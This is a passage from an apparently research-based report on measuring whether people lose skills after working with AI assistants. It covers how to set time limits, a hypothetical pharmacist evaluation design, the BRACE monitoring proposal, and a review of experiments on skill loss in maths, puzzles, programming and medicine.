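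Testers shouldn't set the time limit just by copying how long staff now spend. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a mathematical model of how long people check an AI's draft, predicts that people who trust the AI too much check for no longer than well-calibrated people, usually check for less time, and let more errors through. If an office's staff have grown careless, a limit based on their current habits would reflect that carelessness.

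The tester should use at least two limits, one equal to the deadline and one long enough that almost nobody feels rushed. A pilot without a limit can help set the longer one, as it did for Zhi and colleagues. With three or more limits, the tester can plot accuracy against time and see whether accuracy is still rising at the deadline. If it is, more time or a shorter file might help. If it has levelled off while still low, people need training or different staff need to make the decision.

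Each person should ideally get only one of the limits, assigned at random. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. People who had worked under the timer stayed fast after it disappeared. Among those without AI, the average score was 0.58 without the timer and 0.59 with it, so time pressure seemed to make no difference. It lowered scores sharply, however, when different people did each version. If there are too few staff to split into groups, the tester can hold the sessions on separate days with different files and vary the order.

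The tester also needs to record unfinished cases separately. Suppose a caseworker gets 20 files, half of them faulty, and finishes 12 before time runs out, six faulty and six sound. She catches five of the six faults and wrongly objects to one sound file. These are her scores if the tester counts only the files she finished, and if the tester treats the other eight as files she passed:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
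|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished files only | 83% | 17% | 1.93 | 0 |
| Unfinished files counted as passed | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |

The second row makes her look reluctant to object and less skilled, when she was only slow. But the first row alone would overstate the skill of someone who skips the hard files. The tester should therefore report the score on finished files, the share left unfinished, and the share that was both correct and on time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends that an organisation worried about delay measure how long a decision takes and whether it arrives in time, as well as how well people detect errors.

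The number of unfinished cases doesn't show how much pressure people felt. In the trauma experiment, clinicians ran out of time on only 8 of 816 decisions, but they often answered before hearing all the evidence. Researchers can detect this kind of hurry by recording when people first answer and whether they change their minds.

### Disability and second-language readers

Some people need more time for reasons unrelated to how well they reason, such as dyslexia, poor eyesight, a condition that slows their typing, or working in a second language. If the limit only keeps the test to a convenient length, they should get more time. In the 6,000-word example, the slower reader would need 76 minutes to have the same 36 minutes for thinking. The tester can estimate how much time a reader needs by measuring how fast they read an unrelated text of similar difficulty.

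Letting everyone read the file before the clock starts would also reduce the advantage of fast readers. This suits a test of reconstruction but not one of contradiction detection, because people notice contradictions while they read.

Extra time is harder to justify when the job itself sets the deadline. A doctor treating a bleeding child can't take another five minutes, whatever the reason. During the test, she should still have whatever she uses at work, such as large print, a screen reader or a colleague who reads out the measurements. If she does well with more time but not within the deadline, the hospital may be able to change how it presents the information.

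Dictation and translation software often contains AI, so the access regime should specify what each participant's assistive tools may do. Software that reads a file aloud doesn't do the participant's reasoning, but software that translates or summarises the file might obscure the contradiction they are supposed to find. A human translator should therefore prepare the file beforehand and check that the planted errors are still in it.

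Testers shouldn't assume they know how much a second language slows people down or lowers their scores. All the trainees in Martinelli and colleagues' study were native Italian speakers, but they got 69.7% right in English and 61.0% in Italian. The English and Italian questions were different, so this doesn't mean that the trainees reasoned better in English. To measure the effect of language, a tester would have to write the same questions in both languages and randomly assign each person to one version.

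## How would a complete evaluation be run?

Suppose a group of hospitals is about to give its pharmacists an AI that helps check medication orders. For each order, the AI reads the patient's record and recommends approving, changing or querying the order, and a pharmacist decides. The hospitals want to know whether using the AI makes pharmacists worse at finding prescribing errors without it.

The hospitals, pharmacists and results are invented, but the plan follows the five phases of Trattner's protocol for checking claims: a baseline test, randomised practice, an immediate test with and without the tool, a delayed test on new cases, and a debriefing. This evaluation adds a timed contradiction task and a reconstruction task because pharmacists have to spot conflicts quickly and defend their decisions.

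All the patients are simulated. Trattner advises against withholding AI from real high-stakes decisions when people would normally be entitled to use it. In an earlier study, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, licensed US pharmacists completed 100 mock verifications with an AI's help and 100 without, in random order.

### Who does what

Trattner's full protocol has four groups. One sees the AI's answer first, one sees the evidence and has to commit to a judgment before seeing the answer, one practises without AI, and one spends the same time on something unrelated. These hospitals have already chosen software that shows its recommendation first, so they leave out the evidence-first group and randomly assign pharmacists to the other three:

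| Phase | AI group | Unaided group | No-practice group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: baseline | 24 orders and 2 reconstructions, no AI | Same | Same |
| Weeks 2 to 5: practice | Four one-hour sessions checking orders with the AI | The same orders without AI | Four hours of fire-safety training |
| End of week 5: immediate test | 24 new orders, half of them with the AI | 24 new orders, no AI | 24 new orders, no AI |
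| 7 to 14 days later: delayed test | 24 new orders and 2 new reconstructions, no AI | Same | Same |
| Afterwards | Debriefing | Debriefing | Debriefing |

The main comparison is between the AI group and the unaided group on the delayed test, and the difference between them is Trattner's epistemic transfer effect. Comparing the AI group with the no-practice group shows whether practising with the AI taught people anything. Both practice groups see the correct answers at the end of each session, because otherwise the evaluation would partly measure the effect of feedback.

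Everyone continues their normal work on the wards, where the AI isn't installed yet. The evaluation therefore measures the effect of four hours of practice, which may be much smaller than the effect of a year's use. Trattner warns that a test after a week or two doesn't show how long an effect lasts. To measure the effect of long-term use, hospitals would need a longer trial, such as the stepped double wedge.

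### The two tasks

In each set of 24 orders, 12 contain one planted error and 12 are sound. The hospitals adapt the errors from their own incident reports, as Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) did in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*. Ong and colleagues wrote 91 error scenarios for 40 simulated patients. At least one pharmacist and one doctor graded each scenario, and a third expert settled disagreements.

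The hospitals also borrow their marking rule. A pharmacist gets credit for a faulty order only if she names the drug and the problem, recommends a suitable action and doesn't create a new risk. To get credit for a sound order, she has to approve it.

Pharmacists have two and a half minutes per order, about as long as these hospitals' staff have on a busy shift. The right limit depends heavily on the material. Ong and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for seven or eight complicated patients, or more than 11 minutes each. In Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, two junior pharmacists averaged 2.33 minutes on simpler outpatient prescriptions without AI and 1.12 with it. Each order has its own time limit because, with a single one-hour limit for the immediate test, pharmacists could use the time AI saved them on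 assisted orders to work longer on the unassisted ones.

For the reconstruction task, pharmacists get a patient's record and a finished recommendation, and have 15 minutes per case. One patient is an 84-year-old woman who takes apixaban to prevent blood clots caused by an irregular heartbeat. She weighs 78 kg, and her creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is 138 µmol/L. The recommendation is to halve the usual dose. Under the guideline, patients should get half the dose if they meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 133 µmol/L or more.

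The pharmacist has to cite the evidence for the recommendation and then, like Dora, answer eight questions about what would change it. For example, if the patient's weight fell to 58 kg, the dose should stay halved, but if her creatinine fell to 100, she should get the full dose.

### Keeping the test fair

Under the access regime, pharmacists can use the patient's record, the hospital's dosing guidelines, a standard drug reference and a calculator, but not AI, web search or colleagues. The hospitals also switch off the ordering system's automatic warnings about drug interactions, because these would find some of the errors for the pharmacist. To learn how a ward would cope if only the AI were down, the hospitals would leave the warnings on.

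The unaided tests take place in a supervised room, on computers without internet access. Remote testing would be cheaper, but unsupervised participants might use AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, response times in unsupervised maths assessments fell for word problems, which AI can readily solve, relative to graph problems, which are harder to give to an AI. The relative fall reached 11.6%, and there was no such trend in supervised assessments.

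Software can block some cheating. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) asked online participants to work in full-screen mode, restricted pasting and looked for typing without normal pauses and revisions. It still couldn't rule out AI use on another device.

Supervision doesn't prevent all rule-breaking either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 students put their phones away and were watched by two supervisors in each room. Some still broke the rules in the test right after the learning period. Admitted rule-breaking was 9.6 percentage points more common among students who had just been allowed AI. Excluding everyone who admitted it cut the estimated benefit of AI on that test from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Neither the supervisors nor the students reported any rule-breaking a week later.

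In the pharmacists' immediate test, the AI's recommendation appears beside some orders, so there is no chatbot to leave open. The supervisors record any violations, but the main analysis includes everyone because, as Trattner points out, excluding people for what they did after being assigned to a group can make the groups less comparable. The hospitals separately report results that exclude rule-breakers.

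The AI produces its recommendations for every order in advance so that everyone sees the same ones, and the hospitals record the model version and its instructions. They leave the AI's mistakes in so they can test whether people catch them. They choose the orders so that, in each set of 24, the AI misses two planted errors and objects to one sound order.

There are three such sets, A, B and C, matched for difficulty in a pilot. A third of each group gets them in the order A, B, C, another third gets B, C, A, and the rest get C, A, B. This rotation keeps differences in difficulty from looking like learning or lost skill. Trattner's study used a fixed set of claims in each phase, so he says it can't establish whether anyone gained or lost skill in absolute terms. The hospitals also ask pharmacists not to discuss the cases.

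In the immediate test, a computer randomly picks 12 of the 24 orders for each pharmacist in the AI group to see with the AI's recommendation. These 12 include one of the two errors that the AI missed. The computer also shuffles the sequence, so tiredness affects assisted and unassisted work equally. Pharmacists may still use what they learn from one assisted order on the next. Comparing only each person's first order would avoid this, but would leave just one answer each.

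Two markers score every written answer without knowing who wrote it, the writer's group or the phase. Pharmacists fill in fixed boxes for the drug, problem, evidence and action, because in free text a marker might recognise phrases picked up from the AI. If a pharmacist objects to a supposedly sound order, the expert panel reviews it without knowing the pharmacist's group, since experts sometimes miss errors. When Liu and colleagues rechecked prescriptions that their experts had passed, they found three that were faulty.

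### How many pharmacists?

The primary outcome is the share of orders each pharmacist handles correctly within the time limit in the delayed test. The hospitals decide in advance that a difference of 5 percentage points would matter. Half the orders are faulty, so if the whole difference came from missed errors, pharmacists would be missing one more error in every ten.

The hospitals want 60 pharmacists per group to complete the delayed test and expect 80% to return. They therefore need

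60 / 0.80 = 75 recruits per group

or 225 in all. Adding 20% to 60 is a common mistake. It gives 72 recruits, of whom only about 58 would return. Even with 75, a group has a little under an even chance of ending up with fewer than 60, so Trattner recommends a margin if the minimum is firm. If each person independently has an 80% chance of returning, 80 recruits would give a group about a 90% chance of reaching 60.

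Paying people to return can reduce the number of recruits needed. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending only the first session and $50 for attending both, and 205 of 211 came back. At that return rate, 62 recruits per group would be enough. To encourage effort, the hospitals give prizes for good scores, but rank pharmacists only against others in their own group. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, so that people without AI weren't competing for money with people who had it.

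Sixty people per group is still a compromise. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points after adjusting for baseline scores, and the AI and unaided groups are truly equal, the evaluation would have about a 73% chance of showing that they differ by less than 5 points. It would also have too few people to test a second, longer time limit. Trattner recommends simulating the whole design beforehand, including differences between cases, because adding people can't fully make up for having too few cases.

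### Reading the results

Suppose that 60 people in each group return for the delayed test, 70 from the AI group take the immediate test, and the results are as follows:

| Measure | Scores | Difference, in points | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed test, orders: AI group v. unaided group | 72% v. 73% | −1 | 90%: −4.0 to 2.0 | Equivalent within 5 points |
| Delayed test, orders: AI group v. no-practice group | 72% v. 63% | +9 | 95%: 5.4 to 12.6 | AI group better |
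| Immediate test, orders: AI on v. off | 86% v. 74% | +12 | 95%: 8 to 16 | AI helps |
| Immediate test, errors the AI missed: AI on v. off | 30% v. 51% | −21 | 95%: −37 to −5 | AI harms |
| Delayed test, reconstruction questions: AI group v. unaided group | 66% v. 71% | −5 | 90%: −10.4 to 0.4 | Unresolved |

People who practiced with the AI checked orders as well as those who practiced without it, and clearly better than those who had fire-safety training. The AI also helps while it is on, so its advantage over unaided practice lasts only while people can use it.

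The AI helped on average, but pharmacists found fewer of the errors it missed when its recommendation was on screen (21 of 70 cases, compared with 36 of 70 without it). Something similar happened in Ong and colleagues' real experiment, which had only six pharmacists. Their overall accuracy was 61% with the AI and 46% without it, though the differences between conditions weren't statistically significant. On dosing errors, their accuracy was lower with the AI, at 43% compared with 52% without it.

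The hospitals also check d′ in the delayed test. Suppose the AI group caught 58% of planted errors with 14% false alarms, and the unaided group caught 62% with 16%. Their d′ values would be nearly the same, at about 1.28 and 1.30.

The reconstruction result is inconclusive. The hospitals had decided that a difference of 10 points would matter on this task, where scores vary more between people. The 90% interval extends just past −10, so they can't call the groups equivalent, and it includes zero, so they can't say that AI practice did harm. Widening the bound to 11 points now would let them call the groups equivalent, but only because they chose the new bound after seeing the data. If the true difference is 5 points and scores have a standard deviation of 18, a new study would need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. It would need fewer people if each person completed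 more reconstruction cases.

Fifteen of the 75 recruits in each group didn't return, which could change even the main result. If the missing people in the AI group would have scored 10 points lower than those who returned, while the missing people in the unaided group were typical, the AI group's average would fall by 2 points. The difference would then be −3 and the interval would reach about −6, so the groups would no longer count as equivalent. Trattner recommends reporting calculations like this one because different kinds of people may drop out of each group even when the return rates are similar.

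At the debriefing, everyone learns where the errors were and which of the AI's recommendations were wrong. If a baseline answer shows that a pharmacist dangerously misunderstands a dosing rule, the hospitals tell her at once, because she may make the same mistake with a real patient the next morning. They note the correction in her study record. Pharmacists receive their own scores, while managers see only group results.

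### Testing as part of ordinary work

A one-off evaluation can't follow each pharmacist through years of AI use. Greengrass proposes a method called Bounded Reciprocal Adaptation for Clinician Engagement (BRACE) for following doctors and other clinicians over time. It combines records of how clinicians use the AI in ordinary work with periodic tests they take without it. Nobody has yet shown that BRACE works.

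The everyday records, which Greengrass calls Tier 1, show how much of the reasoning a clinician did herself. Before showing its own list of possible diagnoses, the AI asks for hers, the findings that would distinguish them, and her confidence. It does this only where it is safe, and she can decline. The system also records whether she checks a recommendation that it has marked as uncertain, and how often a wrong recommendation leads her to abandon a correct judgment.

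The AI-off tests, called Tier 2, check whether this reasoning predicts what she can do alone. Before she starts using the AI, she works through a set of cases without it. She then works through a comparable set with the AI, some of whose recommendations are misleading. Each case reveals evidence in stages, and she revises her judgment and confidence at each stage. Her results on the first set are her personal baseline for later AI-off tests, which she can refuse.

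Greengrass predicts that clinicians who do more of the important reasoning during AI-supported cases will later do better without the AI. BRACE's central claim would fail if the amount and type of reasoning didn't predict later performance after allowing for starting ability and case difficulty. Case difficulty matters because people get more help with harder cases, so heavy support could accompany poor scores without causing them. Even if the prediction held, that wouldn't show that the reasoning caused the better performance. To test that, Greengrass says, researchers would also have to deliberately vary parts of the system, such as when the AI reveals its answer.

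### Who should see the results?

Greengrass would keep all these individual records out of appraisals, credentialing, employment decisions and discipline, mainly because the records are useful only if doctors fill them in honestly. When a doctor tells a colleague "I'm not sure, but it might be her heart", the remark is soon forgotten. If the doctor types it into a permanent record that a manager may read, she has a reason to leave out her doubts, and the system needs those doubts to help her learn.

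He also argues that the records are poor evidence of competence. A doctor may accept a bad recommendation because she reasons poorly, or because the case was unusual, the screen was confusing or the AI lacked information. The records don't show which of these was the cause. BRACE may therefore use them to adjust the help she gets with one type of case, but not to give her a general rating or compare her with colleagues. An audit would check that the system hadn't started judging people.

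Information could leave a clinician's private record in two ways. She could separately consent to including her data in group results large enough to hide her identity, or she could ask for an anonymous expert review of a possible AI error. Refusing to take part wouldn't reduce the AI's help with her cases, and her manager wouldn't find out. Greengrass acknowledges that institutions tend to find new uses for data once they have it, so these limits may not last. Volunteers may also differ from those who refuse, and the extra prompts and tests take time.

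Because these tests are optional and their results are private, they can't meet an employer's legitimate need. A hospital must know whether the pharmacist on duty can check orders if the AI fails on a Sunday night. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that surgeons should maintain their ability to work without AI and be assessed on it periodically, citing aviation's emphasis on manual flying. In a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, 70% of lung specialists endorsed governance rules that include a minimum number of procedures without AI. The same paper cautions that interventional pulmonology can't simply copy aviation, because it has no agreed minimum number of procedures or validated competency thresholds.

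Greengrass answers that concerns about competence should be handled by existing clinical governance, which has its own standards of evidence and gives people a right to reply. This works only if clinical governance assesses how people perform without AI.

A hospital could keep the BRACE records private and hold a separate examination for everyone who has to cover when the AI fails. Staff would know in advance what it tested, the passing score, who would see the result and how to appeal. The 24-order test from the invented evaluation would be much too short for this, because estimating one person's score to within about 10 points would take nearly 80 orders, or more than three hours at two and a half minutes each.

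Between examinations, a pharmacist could do badly on every private test and keep working without anyone else knowing. By design, BRACE has no way to send those results to her manager, so a hospital that adopted it would have to hold the examination often enough to keep that risk acceptable.

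## What have experiments found when the AI is taken away?

Nobody has run the pharmacists' evaluation, but several teams have run shorter experiments that make the same basic comparison. In most of these, people who had practised with an AI later did worse without it than people who had practised alone. In others, the AI group did better or the researchers detected no difference. Most of the tests took place within minutes of the practice, and few participants did tasks that resembled their own jobs.

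### School mathematics

The usual reference point is an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school students. Some classes practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some with no AI. Minutes later, everyone took an exam without AI on problems that matched the practice ones. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) compares both AI groups with the students who had no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores.

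A reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues has put the 17% fall in doubt. They got the same estimate, but with much more uncertainty. Bastani and colleagues had assigned whole classrooms to each version, and there were only 44. Six of the 13 classrooms that used the ordinary chatbot had a teacher who taught no class in another group, so it is hard to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's. With methods designed for small numbers of classrooms, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 39% to a rise of about 5% (p = 0.11).

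The practice gains are still clear after the same correction. In practice, students with hints scored more than twice as high as those without AI, but the corrected interval rules out an exam gain of more than about 10%. So even if the ordinary chatbot did no harm, practice scores were a very poor guide to what students could do alone.

### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in the US. In the first, people had 15 fraction problems, which got as hard as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). One randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions in advance, so people could get an answer by typing "answer?". They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the last three problems without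 AI. People could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

The second experiment was an improved version of the first. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college admission test, with five questions before the AI disappeared and three after. On the final three questions, the results were:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, no AI | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no AI |
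|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The true gap is probably smaller than the 16 points in the first row. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that check by copying its answers. This removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group.

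In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues based this exclusion on a short test taken before anyone had the AI. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the AI, so that both groups had to adjust to losing something. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation (p = 0.020), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24).

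Giving up accounts for only part of the gap in scores. Among the problems that people attempted, the AI groups solved about 71%, 79% and 83% in the three experiments, compared with 82%, 83% and 90% for the groups without AI. These figures may still overstate how well the AI groups did, because people probably skip the problems they find hardest. However, participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had less reason to keep trying than a caseworker who has to sign a decision.

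Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes working alone feel harder, but they didn't test this. A more ordinary explanation is that one group had just worked through a dozen fraction problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the other group had copied the answers.

### Logic puzzles

Two experiments from the University of California, Irvine, varied the help itself as well as whether it was available. Participants had to put six objects in order from a set of clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with hints available for a small deduction in points, then alone again for about eight minutes. The "AI" was a simulation that always gave correct hints. The main score was the number of objects correctly placed per minute, which combines speed with accuracy.

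The first, *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 132 people to have no AI, an AI that revealed one object's position, or an AI that revealed three. Most people got much faster at the puzzles. In the final test, the group with one-object hints scored lower than the group without AI. The researchers call this difference significant, but the p-value was 0.08. The group with three-object hints did not differ detectably from the group without AI.

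Surprisingly, the weaker hint did more harm, even though the stronger one did more of the reasoning for people. Wu and colleagues suggest that the weak hint interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. Sometimes it only repeated a clue. The p-value was 0.08, so the result could also be due to chance.

The three-object hints may have raised later scores for strong solvers and lowered them for weak ones, which the average would hide. Among people who had done well in the first phase, those offered these hints later scored 5.19 per minute, compared with 4.82 for the group without AI. Among people who had done badly, those offered the hints scored 2.63, compared with 3.36 for the group without AI. The researchers measured starting ability before anyone saw a hint, so these are comparisons between randomised groups. But each group had only about 20 people, and the paper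 doesn't report a direct test of whether the hints widened the gap between strong and weak solvers.

The August experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of a one-object hint among 124 people. Between the first and last phases, scores rose by 1.95 objects per minute for people without AI, 1.66 for those with expensive hints and 1.32 for those with cheap hints. This order fits the idea that relying on hints slows learning, but the difference between cheap hints and no AI was significant only by a lenient one-sided test (p < 0.10).

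Accuracy in the final phase was almost the same in all three groups (p = 0.91), but speed differed more clearly. People who had been able to buy cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people without AI (p = 0.01). At those speeds, they would finish about 4.3 puzzles in eight minutes instead of 5.2. A test with no time limit that counted only correct answers would have shown no effect.

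These comparisons measure the effect of offering hints, which may be smaller than the effect of using them. In the August experiment, 33 of the 82 people who could buy a hint never did.

### Programmers learning a library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a project from the AI company Anthropic, describes the experiment closest to professional work. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had coded for at least seven years, to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and a random half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on what they had just used.

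The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). The paper reports this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions where people had to find errors in code, which is a form of contradiction detection. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. They hadn't planned this breakdown, so the result needs to be replicated.

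Their pilots also show how hard it is to stop people from using AI in online experiments. In the first, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, with stricter warnings, about 25% did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use AI on their final questions, but some may have done so, and it is hard to know which group this would have helped.

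### People who asked for the answer

All the experiments so far compared randomly assigned groups. The same papers also compare people within the AI groups by how they used the AI. These differences are often larger than those between the randomly assigned groups, but people chose how much help to ask for, so how they used the AI may not be the cause.

In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI (77%). The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI at all, solved 89%. Access to an AI they didn't use is unlikely to have made them 12 points better than the group without AI. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, even though three easy questions beforehand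 hadn't shown it. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less interested, so we can't conclude from these results that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't.

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by matching 24 heavy users of hints with non-users who had scored about the same in the first phase. In the final phase, the heavy users put 4.15 of the six objects in the right place on average, compared with 4.99 for their matches, and took 116 seconds per puzzle instead of 78. But matching on first-phase scores doesn't account for people who got stuck or bored afterward, who may have asked for more hints and also done worse later.

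In the August experiment, the number of requests didn't predict improvement once the researchers allowed for starting ability and the share of time people spent working alone. That share did predict improvement, but people chose it themselves, just as they chose how many requests to make.

Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six groups by how they used it. Four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two people who also had it write the code, but then asked questions to understand it, averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. These groups are too small to show that asking questions caused the higher scores, but they suggest instructions worth testing, such as telling a random half of programmers to ask follow-up questions.

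An employer doesn't need to know why people struggle without the AI to predict who will. In the August experiment, a forecast based on scores from the middle phase overestimated the later unaided scores of people who had used hints by an average of 0.22 objects per minute, and underestimated everyone else's by 0.15.

### Experiments that found no loss, or a gain

Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, had people play a game in which they intercepted moving targets before the targets escaped. An AI suggested the best moves, and the researchers varied when players had this help. Players did better with it, but the researchers detected no effect on their learning. It may matter that the AI only suggested moves, because players still had to make them and so kept practising part of the task.

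An AI can also leave people better at a task. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional characters. People did five cases alone, 14 with or without an AI, and then five more alone. The AI was right about 71% of the time. It gave some people only the reasons for its choice, and gave others a contrastive explanation of why its choice was better than the one they would probably have made. For example, it might explain why running is better than Pilates for someone who wants to lose weight.

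People who had seen these contrastive explanations got 47% of the final cases right, compared with 32% for people who had worked without AI. They also did significantly better than people who had seen the ordinary explanations. The 15-point gap may be too large because Buçinca and colleagues removed people who scored below 20% during the middle phase from the AI groups, but not from the group without AI. Liu and colleagues' first experiment had much the same problem, though here the exclusions favoured the AI. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation isn't affected.

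In an earlier experiment, Gajos and Mamykina (*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, 2022) found that people learned when the AI gave only an explanation and left the decision to them, but found no evidence of learning when it also gave a recommendation.

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI later wrote better ones than people who practised alone, despite putting in less effort. In a second experiment, the AI users again did better than those who practised alone, but no better than those who only saw an AI-written letter. The AI users seem to have learned from a good example, which a human writer could also have provided.

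These gains don't necessarily conflict with the losses Liu and colleagues found. In the cover-letter and exercise experiments, the AI gave people examples or explanations that the comparison group lacked. In the fraction experiments, the comparison group saw the solution after every mistake, so people had less to learn from the AI, which mostly saved them work.

Some of what people learn from an AI is wrong. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a medical-training experiment by Vicente and colleagues (2025) in which an AI was accurate on most cases but consistently wrong on one type. When people later worked alone, those who had used the AI got 26% of that type wrong, compared with 1% for those who hadn't. They made slightly fewer errors on other cases, about 0% against 2%. This is the mis-skilling that Greengrass describes, and an average score across all cases could have hidden it.

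### Tests after weeks

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new headlines without the chatbot. Accuracy rose by about 21 points during the discussions. But accuracy on the new headlines was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes.

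The study had no group that judged headlines for four weeks without AI. People may have grown bored or careless, or the later items may have been harder. The new items also came at the end of a 40-minute session, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may have contributed.

The judgments at the start of each session are closer to a delayed test, because people had gone two weeks without the chatbot. Accuracy on these judgments fell by 6.8 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. If the items were equally hard, this rules out much improvement from the discussions but doesn't establish a loss.

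Two experiments that had a comparison group and tested people after a delay found opposite results. Fan reports that Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. In Contractor and Reyes's supervised experiment, students who had used an AI did better on an unaided test and kept most of their advantage a week later. Students who had asked for explanations kept their gains, while those who had asked for text did not, but again the students had chosen what to ask for.

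The longest practice period was 12 weeks of chess training, described in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. Some students could ask an AI for help whenever they liked, while for others the system controlled the help. Requests in the first group rose from about 5 per game to 11. Those students learned less than the others, and according to Knowledge at Wharton, the difference was still there weeks after the training ended. One student admitted that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on". The experiment compared two ways of providing AI help, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without any.

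### From minutes to months

Testing people immediately after the AI is taken away is right for some purposes. If the AI fails in the middle of a pharmacist's shift, she has to carry on at once after hours of assisted work. Even if she might be back to normal by the morning, that wouldn't help her next patient.

A test after ten minutes of AI use can't tell an employer whether a year of use has weakened people's ability. A drop in performance might disappear once people have done a few problems alone, and three questions are too few to show a recovery. The 6-point gap in the second fractions experiment also can't be scaled up to estimate the effect of a year's use, because the loss might grow as people go months without practice or shrink as they learn which answers to check.

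The participants' experience matters too. Fan distinguishes using an existing skill from forming a new one, and notes that controlled experiments mostly study the second. They are therefore most informative about trainees and about experienced people facing something new, like Shen and Tamkin's programmers. A pharmacist who has checked orders for 15 years loses little practice, compared with what she has already had, by using an AI for half an hour. The evidence on whether people like her lose skill over months comes mainly from fields such as colonoscopy and aviation.

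The kind of AI may also matter. Most of these experiments used chatbots or simulated hints, and a person who types a question has to think at least a little about the problem. Shen and Tamkin expect greater losses with agents that do the whole task, but they didn't test one.

None of these experiments asked people to rebuild the argument for a decision from a case file. The table shows how close they came to each part of the full test:

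| Part of the test | Closest experiments | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction detection | Shen and Tamkin | Finding errors in code |
| | Rani and colleagues | Telling fake news items from real ones |
| Reconstruction | Shen and Tamkin | Explaining concepts and what code does, but not the case for a decision |
| Time limit | Wu and colleagues; *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* | Unaided phases of about eight minutes, scored partly on speed |
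| Delay of a week or more | Contractor and Reyes | One week |
| | Trattner | About eight days |
| | Rani and colleagues | Two weeks between sessions, with no group that never used AI |
| | Barcaui | 45 days |

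## Do experienced professionals lose the ability?

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose an ability by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI before and after the centres began using it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

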